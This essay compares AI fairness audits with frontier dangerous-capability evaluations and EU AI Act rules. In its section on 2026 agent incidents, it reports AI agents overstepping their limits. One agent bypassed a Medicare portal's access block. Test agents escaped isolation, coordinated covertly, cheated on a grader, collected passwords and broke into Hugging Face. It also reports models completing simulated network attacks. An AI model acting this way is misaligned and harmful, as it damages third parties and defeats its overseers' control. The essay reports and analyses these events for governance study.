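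How much an error matters also depends on how the score is used. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which defendants scored as high-risk get a longer sentence and everyone else gets a shorter one. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between two groups' average sentences then equals the difference between the longer and shorter sentences multiplied by the difference in the groups' false-positive rates. If the sentences differed by two years and the false-positive rates by 20 percentage points, the gap would be almost five months. Some courts instead use risk scores to decide who gets help, in which case a false positive may be a benefit. In hiring, a false positive usually benefits the applicant, so a regulator who applied the COMPAS debate to employment without adapting it might focus on the wrong error.

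*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made a different kind of audit prominent. They tested three commercial programs that classified a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Overall accuracy figures had hidden the problem, and separate figures for sex and skin type would have hidden it too, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women.

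The companies could make fewer mistakes about darker-skinned women without making more about anyone else, so they did not face a trade-off like the one in COMPAS. Equal accuracy would not settle whether anyone should sell a program that guesses people's sex, and many AI ethics researchers would consider that question more important.

### From threat model to decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, with what skills and resources, and by what route. The evaluator then chooses a task that stands in for part of that route, since a realistic test could itself be dangerous. The next step is elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance. The evaluator also needs a comparison, usually people doing the same task without the model, and a threshold for how much improvement would be worrying. Finally, somebody has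 to decide what to do about the result.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually thorough test of this kind. The threat model was a novice who wants to acquire dangerous laboratory skills without an expert's help. Five laboratory tasks, which together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, served as the stand-in. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 with their safety filters turned off. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use such models, then up to 39 sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks.

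The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that much of the skill the novices lacked was easier to show than to explain in writing.

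The result is less reassuring than it looks because nearly everyone failed, which left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a developer had decided in advance to add safeguards once a model doubled novices' success, it could not have used this trial to decide whether to add them. The field also has no agreed standard for how much help from a model is unacceptable.

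Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out why the models had helped so little. They found that the models had often given wrong advice. About half of the people who got as far as requesting materials for one central task then tried something that could not have worked, so a lack of practical skill was only part of the explanation. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is best treated as evidence about mid-2025 and not much later.

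Computer-based tests suggest the opposite. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts working without models on three of the four question sets that had an expert baseline. The two studies are compatible because this one tested whether people could solve problems on a screen, while the other tested whether they could do hands-on work successfully. The hands-on test is closer to the threat that worries biosecurity specialists, but it is slow and expensive to run, and newer models had been released before its results came out.

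### The network-attack tests

Cybersecurity evaluations often have no human participants, because one of the threats they cover is a model that attacks on its own once someone gives it a target. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one such test from April 2026. The institute, a British government body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours or so. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

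The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network.

By December the institute had a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design and build, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

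This is strong evidence of progress, though the test had flaws that favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several, including that no human or AI team responded to the attack and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The test did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which was the main question in the biology trial.

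Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one, and urged organisations to fix security flaws within hours instead of days. The immediate decision after this evaluation, how quickly to fix those flaws, was therefore up to the organisations that might be attacked. Whether a developer should hold back a model after such a result depends on the release thresholds that companies set for themselves.

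### What counts as evidence

An audit of the hiring tool measures how the tool affects a population, so the result depends on who applies and where the chain sets the cut-off. The same software could pass its audit in one city and fail in another because the applicants were different. A capability evaluation instead measures what a model can do under favourable conditions, whether or not anyone ever uses it that way.

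Fairness audits and dangerous-capability evaluations also draw on different people's experience. In the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mapped, work on AI ethics had long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while work on AI safety was mostly about anticipating what a model's capabilities might lead to. An applicant who uses a screen reader might tell an auditor that the online form timed out before she could finish it, a problem that a table of scores would not show. Capability evaluators rely mainly on specialists in security or biology, because there may not yet be any victims to ask. The participants in the biology trial were mostly undergraduates standing in for attackers, and they were motivated by an hourly wage and a completion bonus rather than by a cause.

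This reliance on experts is hard to avoid, but a specialist who can tell whether an attack on a benefits office would work may have little idea what happens to claimants when the payments stop. Statistical fairness audits can have the same weakness. ProPublica's error rates, for example, came from court records and could be calculated without speaking to a defendant.

Averages matter more in an audit than in a capability evaluation. Nobody would buy the hiring tool if it were right only three times in ten, but a model that completes a network attack that often is alarming because an attacker can keep trying. Ten independent attempts, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, would give about a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts would be less independent because a failed one might alert the defenders, a possibility that the test of Mythos Preview left out.

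The biology trial fits a little awkwardly here because it was built to estimate an average effect, which randomized trials do very well. Biosecurity specialists fear someone who might have more patience than the average volunteer, some scientific training and a better idea of what to ask. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and a much larger trial with the same kind of participants would have the same limitation.

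Fairness auditors also have to check extreme cases. If the tool rejects every applicant with a particular disability, the average for all disabled applicants may still look acceptable. *Gender Shades* found its most striking result by looking at a smaller group than people usually did. However, figures for smaller groups are noisier. With 50 applicants and a true pass rate of 20 per cent, chance alone would typically move the observed rate by about six percentage points.

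An audit may find no disparity only because it covered too few people or used a convenient metric. Because of Chouldechova's result, a vendor whose tool fails on error rates can often truthfully claim predictive parity, as Northpointe did. The best protection is to choose the metric before seeing the numbers, and in some places the law partly determines which metric to use.

A null result in a capability evaluation is harder to interpret, because the evaluator is trying to show that something can't happen. In April 2026 Mythos Preview failed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute pointed out that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, since the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. This caution was justified in May, when the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability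 advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are more informative because two other models had solved the same network, so the task was possible. But better tools or a human steering the model might have changed the outcome. Both kinds of null result also suit the system's developer, so a developer that pays for its own testing has some reason to prefer a weak test.

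### When there is no single decision to audit

The hiring tool is easy to audit because it makes one kind of decision repeatedly. A general-purpose model does many jobs, so it has no overall false-positive rate, but an auditor can still test it in one use. If the retail chain replaces its tool with an agent that runs on a flagship model, the auditor can compare pass rates and errors just as before. But the result may not hold for another employer, or even for the same employer after someone rewrites the agent's instructions.

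Researchers who want to assess the model as a whole therefore use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. But models can learn to give the right answer to an obvious question about prejudice. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues borrowed a method from psychology and asked models to pair words with social groups and to make small decisions about imaginary people. They found widespread stereotypes in eight models trained to follow human values. The decisions matter more to an employer, because a biased association does little harm if it never affects the model's recommendations.

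A second difficulty is that equal treatment is sometimes wrong. Angelina Wang and colleagues argued in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that most fairness tests reward models for ignoring group differences, even when a correct answer must mention them. American law on compulsory military service, for example, treats men and women differently, and an answer to the contrary is wrong. They separated questions of fact from questions of value and found that some methods of reducing bias made models worse at recognising relevant differences. Designing a scoring rule therefore involves the same moral choice as COMPAS, though the choice is harder to see.

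Capability benchmarks share several of these weaknesses. The most basic is that the test may not resemble what people care about. The gap between the two biology studies is one example. Another would be a model that answers a questionnaire fairly but ranks applicants unfairly.

On both kinds of test, a score at the top of the scale can also make a model look safer than it is. In its May report, the AI Security Institute used a set of short cybersecurity tasks to estimate the length of task that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. The institute had to limit how much text a model could process on each task, because without that limit the success rates were too high to estimate a trend. On a bias benchmark, by contrast, a high score looks like good news, but a model that has only learned to pass obvious questions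 may still be unfair.

The comparison with people can also be weak. The AI Security Institute had timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks, and had few timings for the six longest, so it used expert guesses to fill the gaps. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. The direction was clear, but a government relying on the exact figure would have had to revise its plans within three months. Bias benchmarks have a similar problem, because people must decide which answer is prejudiced and may disagree.

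Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that transparency and reproducibility concern both fields. ProPublica published its COMPAS data, which let Chouldechova examine the dispute. Vendors of hiring software often keep their data private for commercial reasons. Tests of biological and cyber-attack capabilities have a better reason for secrecy, because a complete description of the test could help an attacker. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity and national-security experts assess the risks of publishing before the trial's results came out. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on that board, but it had no authority over the study's design or conduct.

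## Does any single test separate the two fields?

Fairness auditors and capability evaluators use different methods, but that might only reflect how they were trained. If the two fields have different subjects, some test should place bias in hiring software in one field and a model's skill at attacking networks in the other, and also clearly sort the cases in between. Five criteria are worth trying: when a harm occurs, how certain it is, how severe it is, whether the fault lies in the model or in its use, and whether the cause is a technical failure or an unjust social arrangement.

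### Present or future

The most familiar test is time. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) described AI experts as split between "presentists", who wanted attention for near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted it for long-term AI. This fitted the evidence of its day fairly well, since journalists had already found defendants whom COMPAS had misjudged, but nobody could yet study harm caused by future models.

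But "near-term" and "long-term" each mean several things. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people who used the terms were mixing up four dimensions:

- capabilities: whether the concern is about today's systems or much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether the effects are immediate or far in the future
- certainty: whether people understand the problem well or have to speculate
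- extremity: whether harms of every size matter or mainly the largest

All four are matters of degree, and writers sometimes switched between them within a single definition. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues as those society was already facing, and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. Under these definitions, automated cyber-attacks would count as both.

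Separating a system's capabilities from its impacts makes it easier to see that simple systems can have lasting effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked whether injustices from current algorithms might make society permanently more unequal, and how applications that need large amounts of data were changing expectations of privacy. An applicant whom the hiring tool rejects for her first job at 20 may still earn less at 40, and a later vendor may use her sparse employment record as training data. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed AI Now among the groups that studied the immediate effects of current systems. They thought GovAI mostly studied long-term effects, but of systems at every level of capability. They themselves worked mainly on the long-term effects of fairly simple AI because they thought others had neglected the subject.

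Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, also thought it was a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected. They argued that today's policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on immediate problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning of those working on long-term ones. This is a good reason for the two groups to read each other's work, but fields can depend on each other and still have different subjects.

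Some organisations on the ethics side also deny that they care only about the present. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group, says it takes short-, mid- and long-term risks seriously. But in its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), it objects to a focus on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human ability across most tasks) and on what it calls "longtermist abstractions".

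### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 the time test also failed from the other side, because AI agents belonging to OpenAI entered other organisations' computer systems without permission.

The Australian case began on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found a way round the restriction. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, as calling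 the impact "relatively minor". Even so, it may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was more serious. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got round the controls, exchanged messages through a shared software service and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Most of the agents had already found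 the answer by cheating but reasoned that the grading program would also check how they had found it. It did not, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

The 2023 list of dangerous capabilities included evasion of human control, which has now happened outside the laboratory. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" and that by October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The company found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs. Such intrusions may therefore be unlikely in any one run, but a developer carries out so many runs that rare behaviour will still occur.

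Neither incident provides much evidence about the risk of human extinction. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, thinks the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That offers limited reassurance, because the classic argument for extinction does not require malice. In a thought experiment that Nick Bostrom made popular, a superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible kills everyone, because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. The argument depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources.

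OpenAI describes a small-scale version of that step, in which some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group. The incidents therefore lend some support to one premise of the extinction argument. They do not show that an AI system could defeat people determined to stop it, or that the damage would be permanent. The agents interfered with one another, ran with reduced safeguards and used passwords that people had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI began shutting the tests down on the day a security alert drew attention to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated".

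### Certain or speculative

A second way to separate the fields is by evidence. On this account, ethics researchers study harms they can document, while frontier specialists study harms they have to imagine. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who said he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had set foot on the planet, so he did not see how anyone could work on the problem productively.

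Ng's remark expresses doubt both that the danger is near and that anybody can usefully prepare for it. People often argue about the first doubt when the second is the one in dispute. In 2016 Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was over how important and feasible it was to work on the problem in advance.

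Even the most careful version of the test does not separate the two fields' claims. The biology trial with novices and the simulated network attacks both produced measured results about frontier risks. In AI ethics, an auditor can measure the hiring tool's pass rates but can only guess how much worse off rejected applicants will be in ten years. Predictions that mass surveillance will make whole societies censor themselves are at least as speculative as many predictions about cyber-attacks.

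Risk managers routinely deal with this mixture. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) borrowed the managers' standard chart, which places each risk by likelihood and impact. They tentatively put runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact, but stressed that a proper assessment might move either one. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to leave a risk off the chart. Once a risk is on it, a manager can tolerate the risk, reduce it, pass it to somebody else (such as an insurer) or stop the activity that causes it.

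They also described three risks from AI in public services. Biased decisions are close to certain in the short term. Over a longer period, a government might gradually lose control of water and electricity systems that depend on AI. The least likely risk is a runaway system that destroys humanity, for instance through the chemicals in the water supply. These risks range from near-certain to very unlikely with no obvious place to divide them, and a water company's managers would have to think about all three.

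Sætra and Danaher did not expect the chart to end the dispute, because they distinguished assessing a risk from the politics of risk. Two people could agree on the probability of extinction, but one might still object to putting extinction on the chart because they think doing so lends authority to those who raised it, and better estimates would not change their mind.

### Ordinary or extreme severity

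Severity is a better test. The 2023 definition of a frontier model relies on it, and it classifies the hiring tool and the cyber-capable model correctly. It also matches the reasons people give for their choices. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where GovAI began, openly said that its research agenda focused on extreme risks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023 to warn about it, told CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

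People usually argue for giving priority to extreme harms by multiplying probability by consequence. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that would kill 10 million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, the same as an event that is certain to kill 10,000. The arithmetic is sound, but for AI the probability is usually a personal judgement based on little data. If the true probability were one in a million, the expected toll would be ten deaths.

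The calculation also leaves out who suffers. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that people who think helping the worst off should come first will probably work on social justice, whatever they believe about the odds of catastrophe. Others disagree about whether people alive today have a stronger claim than people who may live later. Anyone who separates the fields by a threshold of severity takes a side in these old disputes in moral philosophy without settling them.

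A threshold can also miss harm that is large only in total. Suppose a government's faulty software wrongly cuts off benefits to 300,000 households. Each case looks like an ordinary administrative error that an appeal could correct, but together they might do more damage than many of the cyber-attacks that frontier specialists study.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024) challenges the severity test more ambitiously in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She argues that harms of the kind AI ethics studies could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. She calls the usual view, that such a catastrophe would be a huge, abrupt event, the decisive hypothesis. The event is usually caused by a superintelligent system, and it wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of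 human history".

Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage. The two hypotheses differ at each step of the causal chain.

| | Decisive hypothesis | Accumulative hypothesis |
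|---|---|---|
| **Source** | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| **Spread** | Rapid, through almost every system that society depends on | Along particular routes, from one group of institutions to the next |
| **Growth** | Each gain in power makes the next easier, and nothing pushes back | Disruptions reinforce one another while society becomes less able to correct them |
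| **Catastrophe** | Follows directly from what the superintelligence does | Follows when a further shock hits a weakened society |

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, called MISTER after the risks it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and democracies have adopted the surveillance methods of authoritarian states. An AI-driven cyber-attack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Because people no longer trust their governments or the news, countries can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

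One of the two objections Kasirzadeh considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, citing Covid-19, which quickly became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies and supply chains recovered.

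The other objection is that nobody could track so many small effects, which would make the hypothesis useless for managing risk. Kasirzadeh answers that its complexity is an advantage, because it directs attention to warning signs and critical thresholds that a simpler model ignores. That may be true, but she doesn't say where the thresholds lie or how anyone would recognise them. She proposes testing the hypothesis with computer simulations. For now, the scenario shows that this route to catastrophe is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

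The scenario also relies on frontier risks more than its purpose suggests. Its trigger is a simultaneous attack on several power grids, and AI-assisted bioterrorism is among the background threats. A frontier specialist could accept the whole story and conclude that the priority is to prevent the attack. Kasirzadeh would want both kinds of work. She recommends central control of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear non-proliferation rules, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

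If she is even partly right, a regulator can't rule out a severe outcome just because each contributing harm is modest. She does not claim that every social harm of AI has existential implications, and the hiring tool on its own presumably has none. The tool's importance shouldn't depend on such implications, because an unfairly rejected applicant has a good complaint even if her rejection does nothing to bring about a collapse.

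### Fault in the model or in its use

One possible division is that frontier specialists worry about models that misbehave, while ethics researchers worry about what employers, police forces and governments do with models that work. The paperclip system and the face-recognition camera at a protest fit this division. It would also help a regulator decide whether to inspect the developer or the customer.

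However, much of each field's best-known work falls on the wrong side of this test. Frontier AI governance has been concerned with deliberate misuse from the beginning, including in the biology trial. In AI ethics, *Gender Shades* found a fault in the programs themselves.

The test also assumes that a fault lies in one place. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face break-in was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Training had rewarded some of the cheating, and the company had given the agents tasks that may have had no solution. People also made mistakes. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that an agent was using a message board and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this discovery was, and the tests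 resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

The Medicare breach raises similar questions about who should have acted. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August but told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, had not detected the intrusion on its own. Its staff saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. In October Kwon apologised to the inquiry in Sydney and said it was better to inform people early, even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

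An AI ethics researcher would recognise this problem from the hiring tool, because in both cases the people affected cannot object to something that only the company knows about.

### Technical failure or unjust arrangement

The last test is whether the problem would remain if the technology worked perfectly. If an agent breaks into a health portal because of flaws in its training, better training removes the problem, but better face recognition makes matters worse when a government uses cameras to follow its critics. Kasirzadeh describes how this can become a cycle in which the government watches more, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance.

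This test comes closest to capturing how researchers in the two fields think. AI safety researchers mostly want systems to do what their designers intended, while many ethics researchers distrust the designers' intentions. It also explains why critics of a biased product are sometimes dissatisfied with an offer to repair it.

But this test separates AI safety from only one part of AI ethics. AI ethics researchers who calculate error rates and adjust cut-offs are also repairing a technical fault. The test also fails for frontier AI governance, much of which concerns social arrangements. A model that follows the instructions of someone planning an attack has not malfunctioned. Competition can also lead two developers to cut short their safety tests, however well their models work.

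### Whose values should a model follow?

Alignment looks like the most technical part of AI safety, so it is a good place to check this last test. At the Australian inquiry, "misalignment" meant that a system took actions its human users did not intend. In that narrow sense the Medicare case is simple, because neither OpenAI nor the Australian government wanted the agent to get round the block, and the difficulty was how to stop it.

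Usually people want different things. Suppose the retail chain tells its hiring agent to avoid applicants who seem likely to take parental leave. An agent that obeys is aligned with the chain, while one that refuses is putting the law, or its developer's policy, ahead of the chain's wishes. Somebody has to decide how to rank the wishes of the developer, the employer, the applicant and the public. A majority vote would not settle this fairly, because most people may be content with a rule that harms a minority. Calculation would not settle it either, just as it does not settle the choice between fairness metrics.

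Ethics researchers have more experience with that kind of decision, but making it would not be enough. If a legislature banned agents from entering computer systems without permission, engineers would still have to make agents obey the ban when a task is hard. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead. Alignment therefore needs both fields, because it takes people who can say whose instructions should count and people who can make a model follow them reliably.

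### Six harder cases

The table applies the five tests to six problems that are harder to classify than a hiring tool or a network attack. A sexual deepfake is a fabricated sexual image or video of a real person, made without their consent. The last column is a judgement about which field has the stronger claim, and a specialist might dispute some entries.

| | Present or future? | Certain or speculative? | Ordinary or extreme? | Model or use? | Failure or arrangement? | Whose subject? |
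|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sexual deepfakes** | Present | Certain | Grave for the victim, far below the frontier threshold | Use, where safeguards are missing | Arrangement | Neither fully |
| **Political persuasion** | Both | Uncertain effect on elections | Anywhere between | Mostly use | Both | Both fields |
| **Mass surveillance** | Present | Use certain, long-term effects less so | Anywhere between | Use | Arrangement | Mainly AI ethics |
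| **Job loss** | Both | Uncertain in scale | Ordinary one by one, possibly extreme in total | Neither is at fault | Arrangement | Neither |
| **Concentration of power** | Both | Partly visible, permanent control speculative | Possibly extreme | Use | Arrangement | Both fields |
| **Agents acting without authorisation** | Present | Certain | Limited so far, possibly extreme | Both | Mostly failure | Mainly frontier AI governance |

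No two columns divide the cases in the same way, and almost every column contains an entry that is "both" or "anywhere between".

Political persuasion falls within both fields. Anderljung and colleagues list tailored disinformation as a dangerous capability, and Kasirzadeh counts manipulation among the social risks that ethics researchers have studied. A frontier governance specialist would probably measure how persuasive a model is, while an ethics researcher would ask which voters a campaign targets and who pays for it.

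People in both fields also care about concentration of power, though they may want opposite remedies. A regulator can supervise three developers more easily than three hundred, so someone who worries mainly about catastrophe might accept a concentrated industry, which AI Now would object to.

Sexual deepfakes fit neither field's methods well. Someone can make them at home with a small model that no definition of "frontier" would cover, and they involve no hiring or sentencing decision whose error rates an auditor could compare. If the victims are mostly women, AI ethics has the better claim to the problem, because the harm is then a form of discrimination as well as an assault on a person's dignity. But the immediate remedies are criminal law and quick removal of the pictures, which lawyers and website moderators know more about.

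Job loss is the clearest example of a harm that belongs to neither field. Suppose the retail chain replaces its entire recruitment department with AI agents. A fairness audit would find no disparity, because everyone in the department lost their job. A capability evaluation would find nothing dangerous, because the agents only read applications and arrange interviews. Some frontier specialists study employment, but neither field has a standard measure of the harm or a threshold at which someone would have to act. Labour economists and trade unions were studying the effects of mass redundancies on people long before either field existed.

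## How do laws divide the two sets of concerns?

A legislature can regulate a harm without assigning it to AI ethics or frontier AI governance, but it must choose what its rules apply to, such as decisions about people, products sold for a particular use, or models. That choice largely determines what officials look for. Under a law about hiring decisions, officials ask which applicants were rejected and whether anyone told them why. Under a law about models above a compute threshold, officials can check a few developers' tests and security before anyone is harmed. The European Union put both kinds of rule in one statute, while American states have mostly passed them separately.

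### Two tracks in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) sorts most AI systems by use. An annex lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications, scoring people for credit and deciding who gets public benefits. The retail chain's hiring tool would therefore be high-risk in Europe, although it is a simple program trained on one company's records. Its vendor would have to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and design the tool so that a person can oversee and override it. The chain would have to assign competent staff to oversee the tool and tell applicants that it uses it. A rejected applicant could ask for an explanation of the tool's part in the decision.

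The Act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, but only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. A retail chain that uses AI to filter job applications does not have to carry one out.

The new general-purpose model comes under different rules. Every developer of such a model must give technical information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this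 class, again using compute as a proxy for capability. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. Developers of models in this class must evaluate them (including by attacking them), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The maximum fine for breaking these duties on either track is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small vendor of high-risk systems, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

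The timetables are now very different. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

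The Commission's main argument for the delay was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) instead treats the delay as one of several signs of growing worry about over-regulation. Both may be true. Either way, in December 2026 the developer of the cyber-capable model had enforceable duties under the Act, and the vendor of the hiring tool had almost none.

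The applicant still had some protection. European equality law already prohibited discrimination in recruitment, and since February 2025 the Act had banned a few practices, such as using AI to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. But she would have to make her case without the documentation the high-risk rules would have required.

If the chain replaced its tool with an agent running on the flagship model, both sets of rules would apply. The model's developer would keep its duties, and the company selling the agent for recruitment would be the provider of a high-risk system. If the chain itself adapted a general chatbot to rank applicants, it could become the provider and take on the vendor's duties as well as its own.

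### Discrimination in the EU code of practice

A code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission explains how developers can meet the duties for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show compliance.

The drafts treated discrimination differently. The first, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its list of systemic risks. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for developers to consider. The final text of July 2025 names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

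- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyber-offence
- harmful manipulation

Discrimination still appears in an appendix, as an example of the wider risks that a signatory should consider when it looks for further systemic risks. A signatory that concludes its model poses no systemic risk of that kind does not have to do the full assessment.

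The legal case for this change depends on the words "specific to" in the Act's definition. A small program like the hiring tool can discriminate as easily as an advanced model, so discrimination is not obviously specific to advanced capabilities. The risk also depends heavily on the model's use, which the high-risk rules were written to cover.

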